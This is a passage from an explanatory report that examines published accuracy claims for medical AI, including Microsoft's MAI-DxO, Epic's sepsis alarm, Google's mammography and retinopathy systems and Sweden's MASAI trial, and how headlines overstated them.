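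Fortune (2025) repeated Microsoft's claim that its AI system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed 85% of more than 300 "real-world cases". Fortune also wrongly reported that MAI-DxO "is trained using the standard Medical Licensing Examination". MAI-DxO is a way of prompting existing models and involves no training. Microsoft's announcement had mentioned the exam only as an earlier test that AI systems now pass almost perfectly.

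Microsoft mainly defends the comparison by arguing that no individual doctor could master the range of diseases in the journal's cases, whereas a language model can combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. Microsoft AI says that barring doctors from using textbooks or consulting colleagues allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with one doctor or a hospital's whole team, but leave the question open.

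The argument about breadth is a good explanation of why the AI wins, but a weaker reason to compare it with a lone generalist, because generalists can refer patients to specialists. Microsoft's comparison is easier to justify where specialists are scarce. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health division, describes the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply as the biggest problem in delivering care. For a patient at a remote clinic, the alternative to AI may be one generalist. But a clinic that can run MAI-DxO has an internet connection, so the relevant comparison is with doctors who can look things up.

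Microsoft used that comparison in a summary of its October 2026 study in *Science*, which the Indian news site ummid.com quotes in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The company compared the AI's score on the journal cases with the 36.1% that generalists scored with references, left out the 22% they scored without them, and said the findings came from a controlled benchmark. The summary was more careful than the 2025 abstract, which included the factor of four.

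Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) likewise reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate as general physicians". By contrast, none of the figures in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* yields the factor of four in its headline.

Another weakness of a ratio of accuracies is that its maximum depends on how badly the doctors did. A perfect system would be five times as accurate as doctors who score 20%, but only about 2.1 times as accurate as doctors who score 46.8%. The table below therefore also gives the reduction in the error rate. For example, the AI misdiagnosed 19.7% of the emergency cases and the doctors misdiagnosed 53.2%, a reduction of 63%.

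| Comparison | Ratio of accuracies | Highest possible ratio | Reduction in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 announcement, no references | 4.3 | 5.0 | 82% |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | about 3.7 | 4.5 | 78% |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 2.3 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 2026, emergency admissions | 1.7 | 2.1 | 63% |

The ratio falls from more than four to less than two mainly because the doctors' scores rose, while the AI's barely changed. The AI's advantage shrinks much less when measured by errors. It still made far fewer mistakes than the doctors in every comparison, but a forecaster who saw only the ratios might conclude that most of the original advantage had disappeared. "Four times as accurate" was a poor summary of a large and fairly stable advantage in a simulation.

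The AI's score held steady, but the model underneath it changed. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* reports that the main 2025 version ran on OpenAI's o3, while the newer system uses GPT-5, so the 2026 study tested an updated product rather than strictly repeating the earlier test. Сизов also reports that, on the study's own data, much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's simulated panel adding further gains. Feng found the same problem in multimodal models. A comparison with doctors can't show how much better MAI-DxO is than GPT-5 alone, which a hospital considering it needs to know.

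The strongest claim is in the titles of two Microsoft AI announcements, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) and *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The score on the hard cases hardly changed between the two, although the change from "path" to "building" suggests progress. Neither study could have tested for medical superintelligence, which involves treating patients as well as diagnosing them.

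Outsiders have had little chance to check the results. In 2025 neither the benchmark nor the system was public, and Microsoft did not say until 2026 that it would share the benchmark with researchers. The planned hospital study in Boston had apparently not begun when the *Science* paper appeared, since King told The Verge that it could start within the next couple of months. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study would test the system on people who have not yet been diagnosed, as Google has begun to do with its AMIE system in a working clinic. Comparing assessments would not show whether the patients fare better.

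### Second opinions in the emergency room

An earlier paper in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), tested OpenAI's o1 model on several reasoning tasks. The experiment that attracted the most attention used records of real emergency-room patients. The model received the text of each patient's record as it stood at triage, after the emergency doctor's first evaluation, and on admission to the hospital, and listed the likely diagnoses each time. Two attending physicians in internal medicine did the same from the same records, and other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

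At triage, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, while the two physicians did so in about half. The gap narrowed as more information was added to the records. The comparison covered fewer than 80 patients at one Boston hospital and only two physicians, neither of whom specialised in emergency medicine. In that field, the first task is often to recognise what could kill the patient in the next few hours, whether or not it is the final diagnosis.

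The press release began with the claim that the AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called that sentence "too optimistic" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Carneiro noted that the task was to produce a second opinion and did not involve making decisions in real time or managing patients. Carneiro considered the paper itself excellent, so the overstatement came from the press release.

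The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Most of its experiments used written teaching cases. Nori and colleagues note that this earlier work presented each case as a fixed description, so the model didn't have to decide what to ask, and that some cases were easier than those used for MAI-DxO.

Some coverage written for doctors was more precise. The epocrates headline *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) names the kind of task, and the article's summary recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until prospective studies have validated them. The experiment supports well the claim that o1 can offer a good second opinion from a written record, but no study has tested whether it makes better decisions than doctors in an emergency room.

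### High scores without the image

A model can also answer a question correctly without using the evidence the question is supposed to test, which is another reason for caution. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu et al., 2025), from Microsoft, tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks that combine text with images such as scans and photographs. It then repeated the questions without the images.

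The models often chose the correct answer even without the image. Sometimes this is legitimate, because the text alone can point to the diagnosis. But several models also beat random guessing on questions that require the image. They may have used clues in the answer options or memorized the published case. Trivial changes to a question's wording or layout could also change a model's answer, and some correct answers came with convincing but wrong explanations. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

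Stress tests take months to run and publish, and by then companies have released better models. This is a strong objection if a test is supposed to establish what AI can't do, because a 2025 model's failure is little help in forecasting what the best model will manage a year later.

The release of newer models is a much weaker defence of the scores. If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without seeing the X-ray, the fault lies partly in the question, and a newer model may score higher on the same benchmark by exploiting the same weakness. The delay affects favourable results too. The o1 model that outdid two physicians in the 2026 paper dates from 2024, so its results probably understate what newer models can do with the same records. GPT-5, from the tested generation, was still in the headlines in October 2026 as the model behind Microsoft's announcement.

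Gu and colleagues' findings don't transfer directly to MAI-DxO, which receives its test results as text.

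## Diagnostic AI tested on data from other hospitals

Most published accuracy figures for diagnostic AI come from tests at the same hospitals that supplied the training data. Enough teams have now tested systems on patients from other hospitals (external validation) to give a fairly good idea of how much accuracy a typical system loses there.

### How much accuracy is lost

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that tested image-reading systems both at home and on outside data. Of the 86 systems, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. Yu and colleagues called a loss substantial if it was at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, and 21 systems (24%) lost that much. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives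 the full distribution as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of systems:

| Change on outside data | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Gained 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Gained 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Lost 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Lost 0.10 or more | 21 |

Since 42 of the 86 systems lost 0.05 or more, the median loss was below 0.05, though probably only just.

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a similar result in 535 papers published between 2015 and 2019. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on outside data, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In about four in five, the loss was 10% or less. The average is rough because it combines different measures, some of diagnosis and others of how accurately software outlined an organ or a tumour.

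A 0.05 drop in AUROC matters more for some claims than for others. If a system's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, it misranks 15% of pairs of ill and healthy patients instead of 10%. That is still far better than chance, so a headline that AI can detect a disease will usually remain true at another hospital, but a headline that AI beats radiologists by 0.03 may not. Radiologists can also do worse on unfamiliar patients, so a fair retest would have the AI and radiologists read the same new scans.

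Neither review covers systems newer than early 2021. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 and found only six that met their criteria. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03 across the four studies that reported the necessary figures. The review's warning that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points comes from a single study, in which a neck fracture detector's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. Specificity rose in two of the other studies. The review's table also appears to contain an error, since it describes one system as finding prostate cancer in scans of the nose and throat. These problems make the review weak evidence that newer systems lose less accuracy at other hospitals.

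Other recent reviews, each covering one medical task, mostly report losses similar to the older ones. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 0.064 in the 27 studies that used an outside centre. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury in the intensive care unit* (2025) reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression from medical imaging* (2026) gives a median AUROC of 0.81 in 40 internal tests and 0.75 in ten external ones. The internal and external tests covered different sets of models, so part of that gap could come from which models researchers chose to test externally.

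Some systems perform no worse on data from other hospitals. The three externally tested studies in *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), on a cancer of the eye, scored about as well or better on outside data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, and a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside data. Both had excellent scores on their original data, and those scores didn't predict which model would do worse elsewhere.

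Rising scores on internal tests don't show that a field is improving. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer After Neoadjuvant Therapy* (2026) reviews models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, the models' AUROCs gradually rose on internal tests but fell on external ones.

These figures come from systems built for particular tasks and don't apply directly to large general-purpose models, which aren't tied to one hospital's data and may have been trained on published cases from anywhere. *DINO-MX* (2025), which describes software for training large vision models, warns that medical versions often lose accuracy at new institutions. But its example is a lung CT system, which outlined the lungs equally well on data from other institutions but did worse there on the disease itself. For language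 models, the nearest equivalent is a test on new cases. Microsoft set aside the 56 newest journal cases while designing MAI-DxO, and the system's score held up on them.

Most diagnostic systems never get an external test. Kelly and colleagues found external tests in 31% of the papers they reviewed. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found them in 21 of 169 studies, and 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test of any kind. Nobody knows how much accuracy the untested systems would lose, but it is probably more than the published average, because developers whose system performs poorly at a second hospital have little reason to publish the result. Kelly and colleagues suspect that such results are missing.

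Almost all of this work also uses old records. Of the studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, 98% were retrospective and none had data on how using the AI affected patients. A retrospective test can show that a system would have spotted a tumour, but a radiologist might have spotted it anyway or ignored the software.

### Why scores fall

Part of the drop in score at a new hospital would occur even with new patients from the original wards, because the best of several scores is usually a little lucky. Scores also depend on the random starting point used in training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected studies that trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting points, and the scores typically varied by about 0.01. Versions that score the same at the original hospital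 can also behave quite differently on unfamiliar data, and the original test gives no way to choose between them.

Dataset shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on, accounts for much of the rest. Scanners produce images with different contrast, hospitals follow different protocols, and patients differ in age and other illnesses. The most obvious differences may not matter most. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) tested a model from a single site on ultrasound clips from many sources. The model scored far below its results at the home site, even when the researchers repeated the test using only clips from linear probes to check whether probe shape was the cause.

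Evidence is mixed on whether training on data from more hospitals helps. Suleman and colleagues noticed smaller losses in performance in two studies that had used several centres. Yu and colleagues, who examined many more systems, found that neither the amount of training data nor the number of institutions had a significant effect.

A system can also learn a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the disease in the training data without being part of it. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the scans of ill patients, another supplies most of the healthy ones, and each prints a different marker in the corner of the image. A model that reads the marker will do very well in training and on the internal test, where the same link holds. At a third hospital everyone's scans have the same marker, so the model can't use it to tell ill patients from healthy ones. *Common pitfalls and recommendations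 for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from chest X-rays. A model could still tell which public collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

Shortcuts can also have a medical origin. Staff often X-ray very sick patients from the front because these patients can't stand for the usual view from behind. A model that recognises which view was used will appear to recognise severe illness.

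A diagnostic AI's score depends on the mix of patients, even if the software and the scanners stay the same. Someone with severe pneumonia is easier to tell from a healthy volunteer than from someone with heart failure, so a test with many plainly healthy people gives a higher score. For example, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm, which estimates a patient's risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They measured an AUROC of 0.89 across nearly 200,000 hospital visits in Massachusetts, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where the decision is harder, the AUROC was 0.75.

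An external test can also overstate an algorithm's performance if it includes too many easy cases. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, the largest gain Yu and colleagues found came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples.

Finally, a cut-off chosen at one hospital may not work at another. For example, a system might give ill patients scores around 70 and healthy ones around 30, with an alarm at 50. If a different scanner at another hospital lowers every score by 25, the system still ranks ill patients above healthy ones, so its AUROC is unchanged, but ill patients now score around 45 and the alarm misses most of them. The hospital could fix this by resetting the cut-off if it had enough confirmed cases of its own. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets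 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that hospitals can rarely do this, and therefore tests X-ray models with their original cut-offs. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026), two simple models for detecting heart murmurs kept their old cut-offs and had a sensitivity of zero on one outside dataset, though neither had done very well on its original dataset.

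### COVID-19 imaging models

In 2020 some countries were short of laboratory tests for COVID-19, and researchers rushed to build AI to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans. Reported accuracy ranged from 88% to 99% among X-ray models based on two popular network designs.

Roberts and colleagues searched for every such paper released between 1 January and 3 October 2020, including those on models that predicted how ill a patient would become. They found 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant. Only 61 of those (62 in the later journal version) documented their methods well enough for a detailed review. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

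Much of the trouble came from the data. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison patients from a collection of pneumonia X-rays, and many of them didn't mention that these patients were children aged one to five. The patients with COVID-19 were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Many teams used public collections to which anyone could upload an image, with no assurance that the patient had the disease. Others used what Roberts and colleagues call Frankenstein datasets, which were assembled from existing collections and released under a new name. A team that trained on one collection and tested on another could therefore use the same images for both without knowing it.

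Thirteen papers reported an external test, but in one of them the "external" collection already contained both of the collections used for training, which leaves twelve. Of 32 diagnostic models with clear image counts, only six were tested on more than 1,000 images. Most papers gave sensitivity and specificity without stating the cut-off, so a hospital couldn't have known which cut-off to use.

Several teams compared their model with the standard laboratory test for COVID-19, but they had used that same test to decide which patients had the disease. Any disagreement with the test therefore counted as an error by the model, so no score could have supported claims that the model was the better test, even with better data.

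Roberts and colleagues arrived at zero by assessing the papers, not by running the models on new patients, so some of the models may have worked. They also excluded several high-quality papers from leading journals because the algorithms were described in too little detail to reproduce, and said this was no judgement on an algorithm's quality. The review shows that the published accuracy figures were nearly worthless as evidence, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can recognise COVID-19 on a scan. That distinction matters to a forecaster, though it hardly mattered to a hospital choosing software in 2020. These were also emergency projects that shared a few bad public datasets, so zero would be far too pessimistic a base rate for medical AI in general.

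### What a positive result means when a disease is rare

A system can keep its sensitivity and specificity at a new hospital and still become much less useful, because the disease is less common there. The quantity that changes is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

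Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. For a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 10,000 people, the formula works out as follows:

| Share who are ill | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive results that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

In the bottom row, the system catches 90 of the 100 ill people, as promised. But it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,900 healthy people, or 990, so there are eleven false alarms for every true one.

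Researchers often build their test sets with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, because this makes the best use of a limited number of scans. This is fine if they report sensitivity and specificity. But a press release that accurately describes the AI as "right 90% of the time" on such a test is badly misleading about screening, where one person in a hundred or fewer may be ill. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem either, since it doesn't depend on prevalence.

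### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems added a sepsis alarm to the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. The alarm recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic built it from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the alarm.

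Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63, which means the alarm lost at least half of its advantage over chance. At a cut-off score of 6, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It went off in 18% of all stays, and about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group an early warning is meant to help.

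Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities, and discounted alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The fall from about 0.80 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what was measured, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

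Epic's definition also meant that the alarm could appear to predict sepsis by detecting what doctors already suspected. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. When a later Michigan study used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the alarm did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

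Epic replied, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher cut-off, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer alerts, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed, and it couldn't have changed the AUROC.

For the first version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as high as any figure Epic had claimed. Epic's figures were too optimistic on average, but Michigan's result might have understated how well the model would work at another hospital.

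Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible model, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients before switching it on. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. In the table, each site's cut-off is set so that the alarm catches 60% of cases.

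| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off needed | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

This time the developer's claim held up. AUROCs at three of the four sites were within or above Epic's claimed range, and Michigan's was 0.01 below it. The second version did better at every site than the first, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The second version also kept most of its performance, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

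The cut-offs vary widely between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but sepsis was less common there, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon.

A hospital that buys the alarm may get worse results than these, for three reasons. Every site had retrained the model, so the study didn't measure how the alarm performs without retraining. The alarm can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that window, 30% of cases at Michigan. Clinicians could also see the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as a correct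 prediction. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the last problem by running the second version silently at nine hospitals, after training it on local data. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The choice of definition alone changed the score by up to 0.09, more than the typical loss from changing hospitals. When they discarded predictions made after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75. At a cut-off that caught 82% of cases by that definition, about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis.

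Even after the record was corrected, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 were using the second, according to Epic. The second version is better but still produces many alerts. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts.

It takes a trial to find out whether the alerts are worth the trouble, because that depends on what happens after an alert. Researchers have run such trials in breast screening. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians, so neither study can show that the alarm gets patients treated sooner.

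## Clinical trials and routine use of medical AI

Trials and studies of routine use can help show whether a disappointing medical AI system was inaccurate, or whether staff ignored it or did not need it. Forecasters need this distinction because a clinic that abandons an AI over slow software has learned little about what the AI can recognise.

### Google's mammogram reader

In January 2020 McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. Their system read old mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and made fewer mistakes than the radiologists who originally read them. On American scans, its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 points lower. On British scans, the differences were 2.7 and 1.2 points. The BBC, CBC and CNBC reported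 the claim that AI could outperform radiologists, according to *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, a statement from UHN, a Toronto hospital network.

The best-known objection was that nobody outside Google could check the work. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020), Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues complained that Google had withheld its code, which Google said depended too much on internal tools and hardware to release. Google's paper also left out settings that another team would need to rebuild the system, including the learning rate for two of its three component networks. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Without such details, the critics argued, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology". They thought the system had great potential and did not argue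 that the result was wrong.

Google itself later retested the claim. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version on mammograms that 115,973 British women had in 2015 and 2016. The AI identified 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist or other specialist to read each scan. Both figures look low because the count includes cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later, some of them probably invisible on the original scan. The AI identified 91.3% of the cancers that screening had caught at the time. It would also have raised a few more false alarms, recalling 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

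The 2020 accuracy claim held up on a large new set of past scans, although Google ran both tests. The AI was also more sensitive than the British service's final decisions, which normally involve two readers and a panel to settle disagreements.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system silently at 12 screening sites in London in 2023, and it immediately flagged far too many women for recall. They raised the cut-off after about two weeks.

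| London service | AI recalls, first cut-off | First reader, same period | AI recalls, second cut-off | First reader, same period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked the scans as well as it had on the old data, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the team had chosen the first cut-off using scans from 2016, and seven years later it no longer fitted. A hospital that had switched the system on without a silent run would have called back hundreds of healthy women. The second cut-off was still too low for one of the two services. Sepsis alarms and chest X-ray models have the same problem with cut-offs.

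The system also faced obstacles unrelated to accuracy. British screening rules require two human readers, and the national software could not accept an AI's result automatically. In a simulation on the old scans, replacing the second reader with the AI cut total reading time by 32% but sent 60% more scans to the panel that settles disagreements. Six years after the headlines, the system had not influenced the care of any woman in these studies.

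### Sweden's MASAI trial

A different company's product has reached a large randomised trial, MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and did not test an AI working alone against a doctor.

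Earlier analyses found that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Detecting more cancers is not always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They tend to be aggressive, and there will be more of them if screening misses dangerous tumours.

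Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results with their colleagues.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

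MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here a much lighter workload. The MASAI team set the margin at 20%, so the AI group's interval cancer rate could be up to 1.20 times the standard group's. The observed ratio was 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed narrowly, because the top of that interval is just below 1.20.

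The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI reduces them. A rough calculation shows that chance could easily produce the observed difference. The two groups were almost the same size, so if AI made no difference, each of the 175 interval cancers was about equally likely to occur in either group. The AI group would then have 87.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √175 / 2 ≈ 6.6. It had 82, which is 0.8 standard deviations lower. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 41% of the time, which is what the trial's p-value of 0.41 means.

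AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presented the reduction as an established effect of AI. The overstatement was already in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the press release from Lund University, which ran the trial. The release gave the 12% figure without mentioning that chance could explain it. It also listed reductions in invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, which the journal article had reported only as descriptive results. It put the drop in large tumours at 19%, but the article's counts (38 against 48) give 21%, the figure AusDoc used.

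The headline reported the weakest of several good results. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), with no increase in false alarms and far less reading for radiologists. A headline such as "AI lets radiologists find more cancers with nearly half the reading" would have been accurate and more impressive.

The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. AI support therefore led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved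 for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. This is some evidence that most of the extra cases were worth finding. It is unknown whether AI support leads to fewer deaths.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. A forecaster in 2020 would have been right to expect that AI would soon be useful for reading mammograms. One who took the headlines literally and expected Google's system to replace radiologists would have been wrong about both the product and its role.

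### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's earlier system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had more trouble when clinics first used it, but later performed well. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes, and doctors look for it in photographs of the retina. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, trained a system on about 128,000 retinal photographs. It achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on two separate test sets.

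Thailand had too few eye specialists to screen everyone promptly. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take weeks. The AI was supposed to give an answer within minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes what Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) saw when nurses used it at 11 clinics.

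The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs that nurses submitted in the first six months, because it was designed to reject any picture too poor to grade reliably. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, which made it hard to take good photographs. Under the study's rules, a patient whose picture the AI rejected had to visit a specialist, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. For some patients, this meant a day off work and a long journey. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

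These were workflow failures, and the study did not measure diagnostic accuracy. But they matter for interpreting the AUROC of 0.99, which covers only photographs the system accepts for grading. If it rejects a fifth of patients' photographs, the clinic needs another plan for those patients.

Prospective tests supported the accuracy claim. At two Indian hospitals in 2019, Gulshan and colleagues measured sensitivities of 89% and 92% and specificities of 92% and 95%, which roughly matched or exceeded those of the hospitals' own graders. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the AI had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same images. Specificity was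 about 95% for both.

Two years after the 2020 study, this system was outperforming specialists on live cases in the same country. The 2020 study alone might have made it seem overhyped. Neither prospective study measured whether fewer people went blind, which would depend on how many of the people the AI referred received treatment.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then promoted the name heavily in medicine. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, took a cancer patient's details and ranked possible treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had a separate Watson project, often confused with this one, which it abandoned after spending about $62 million.

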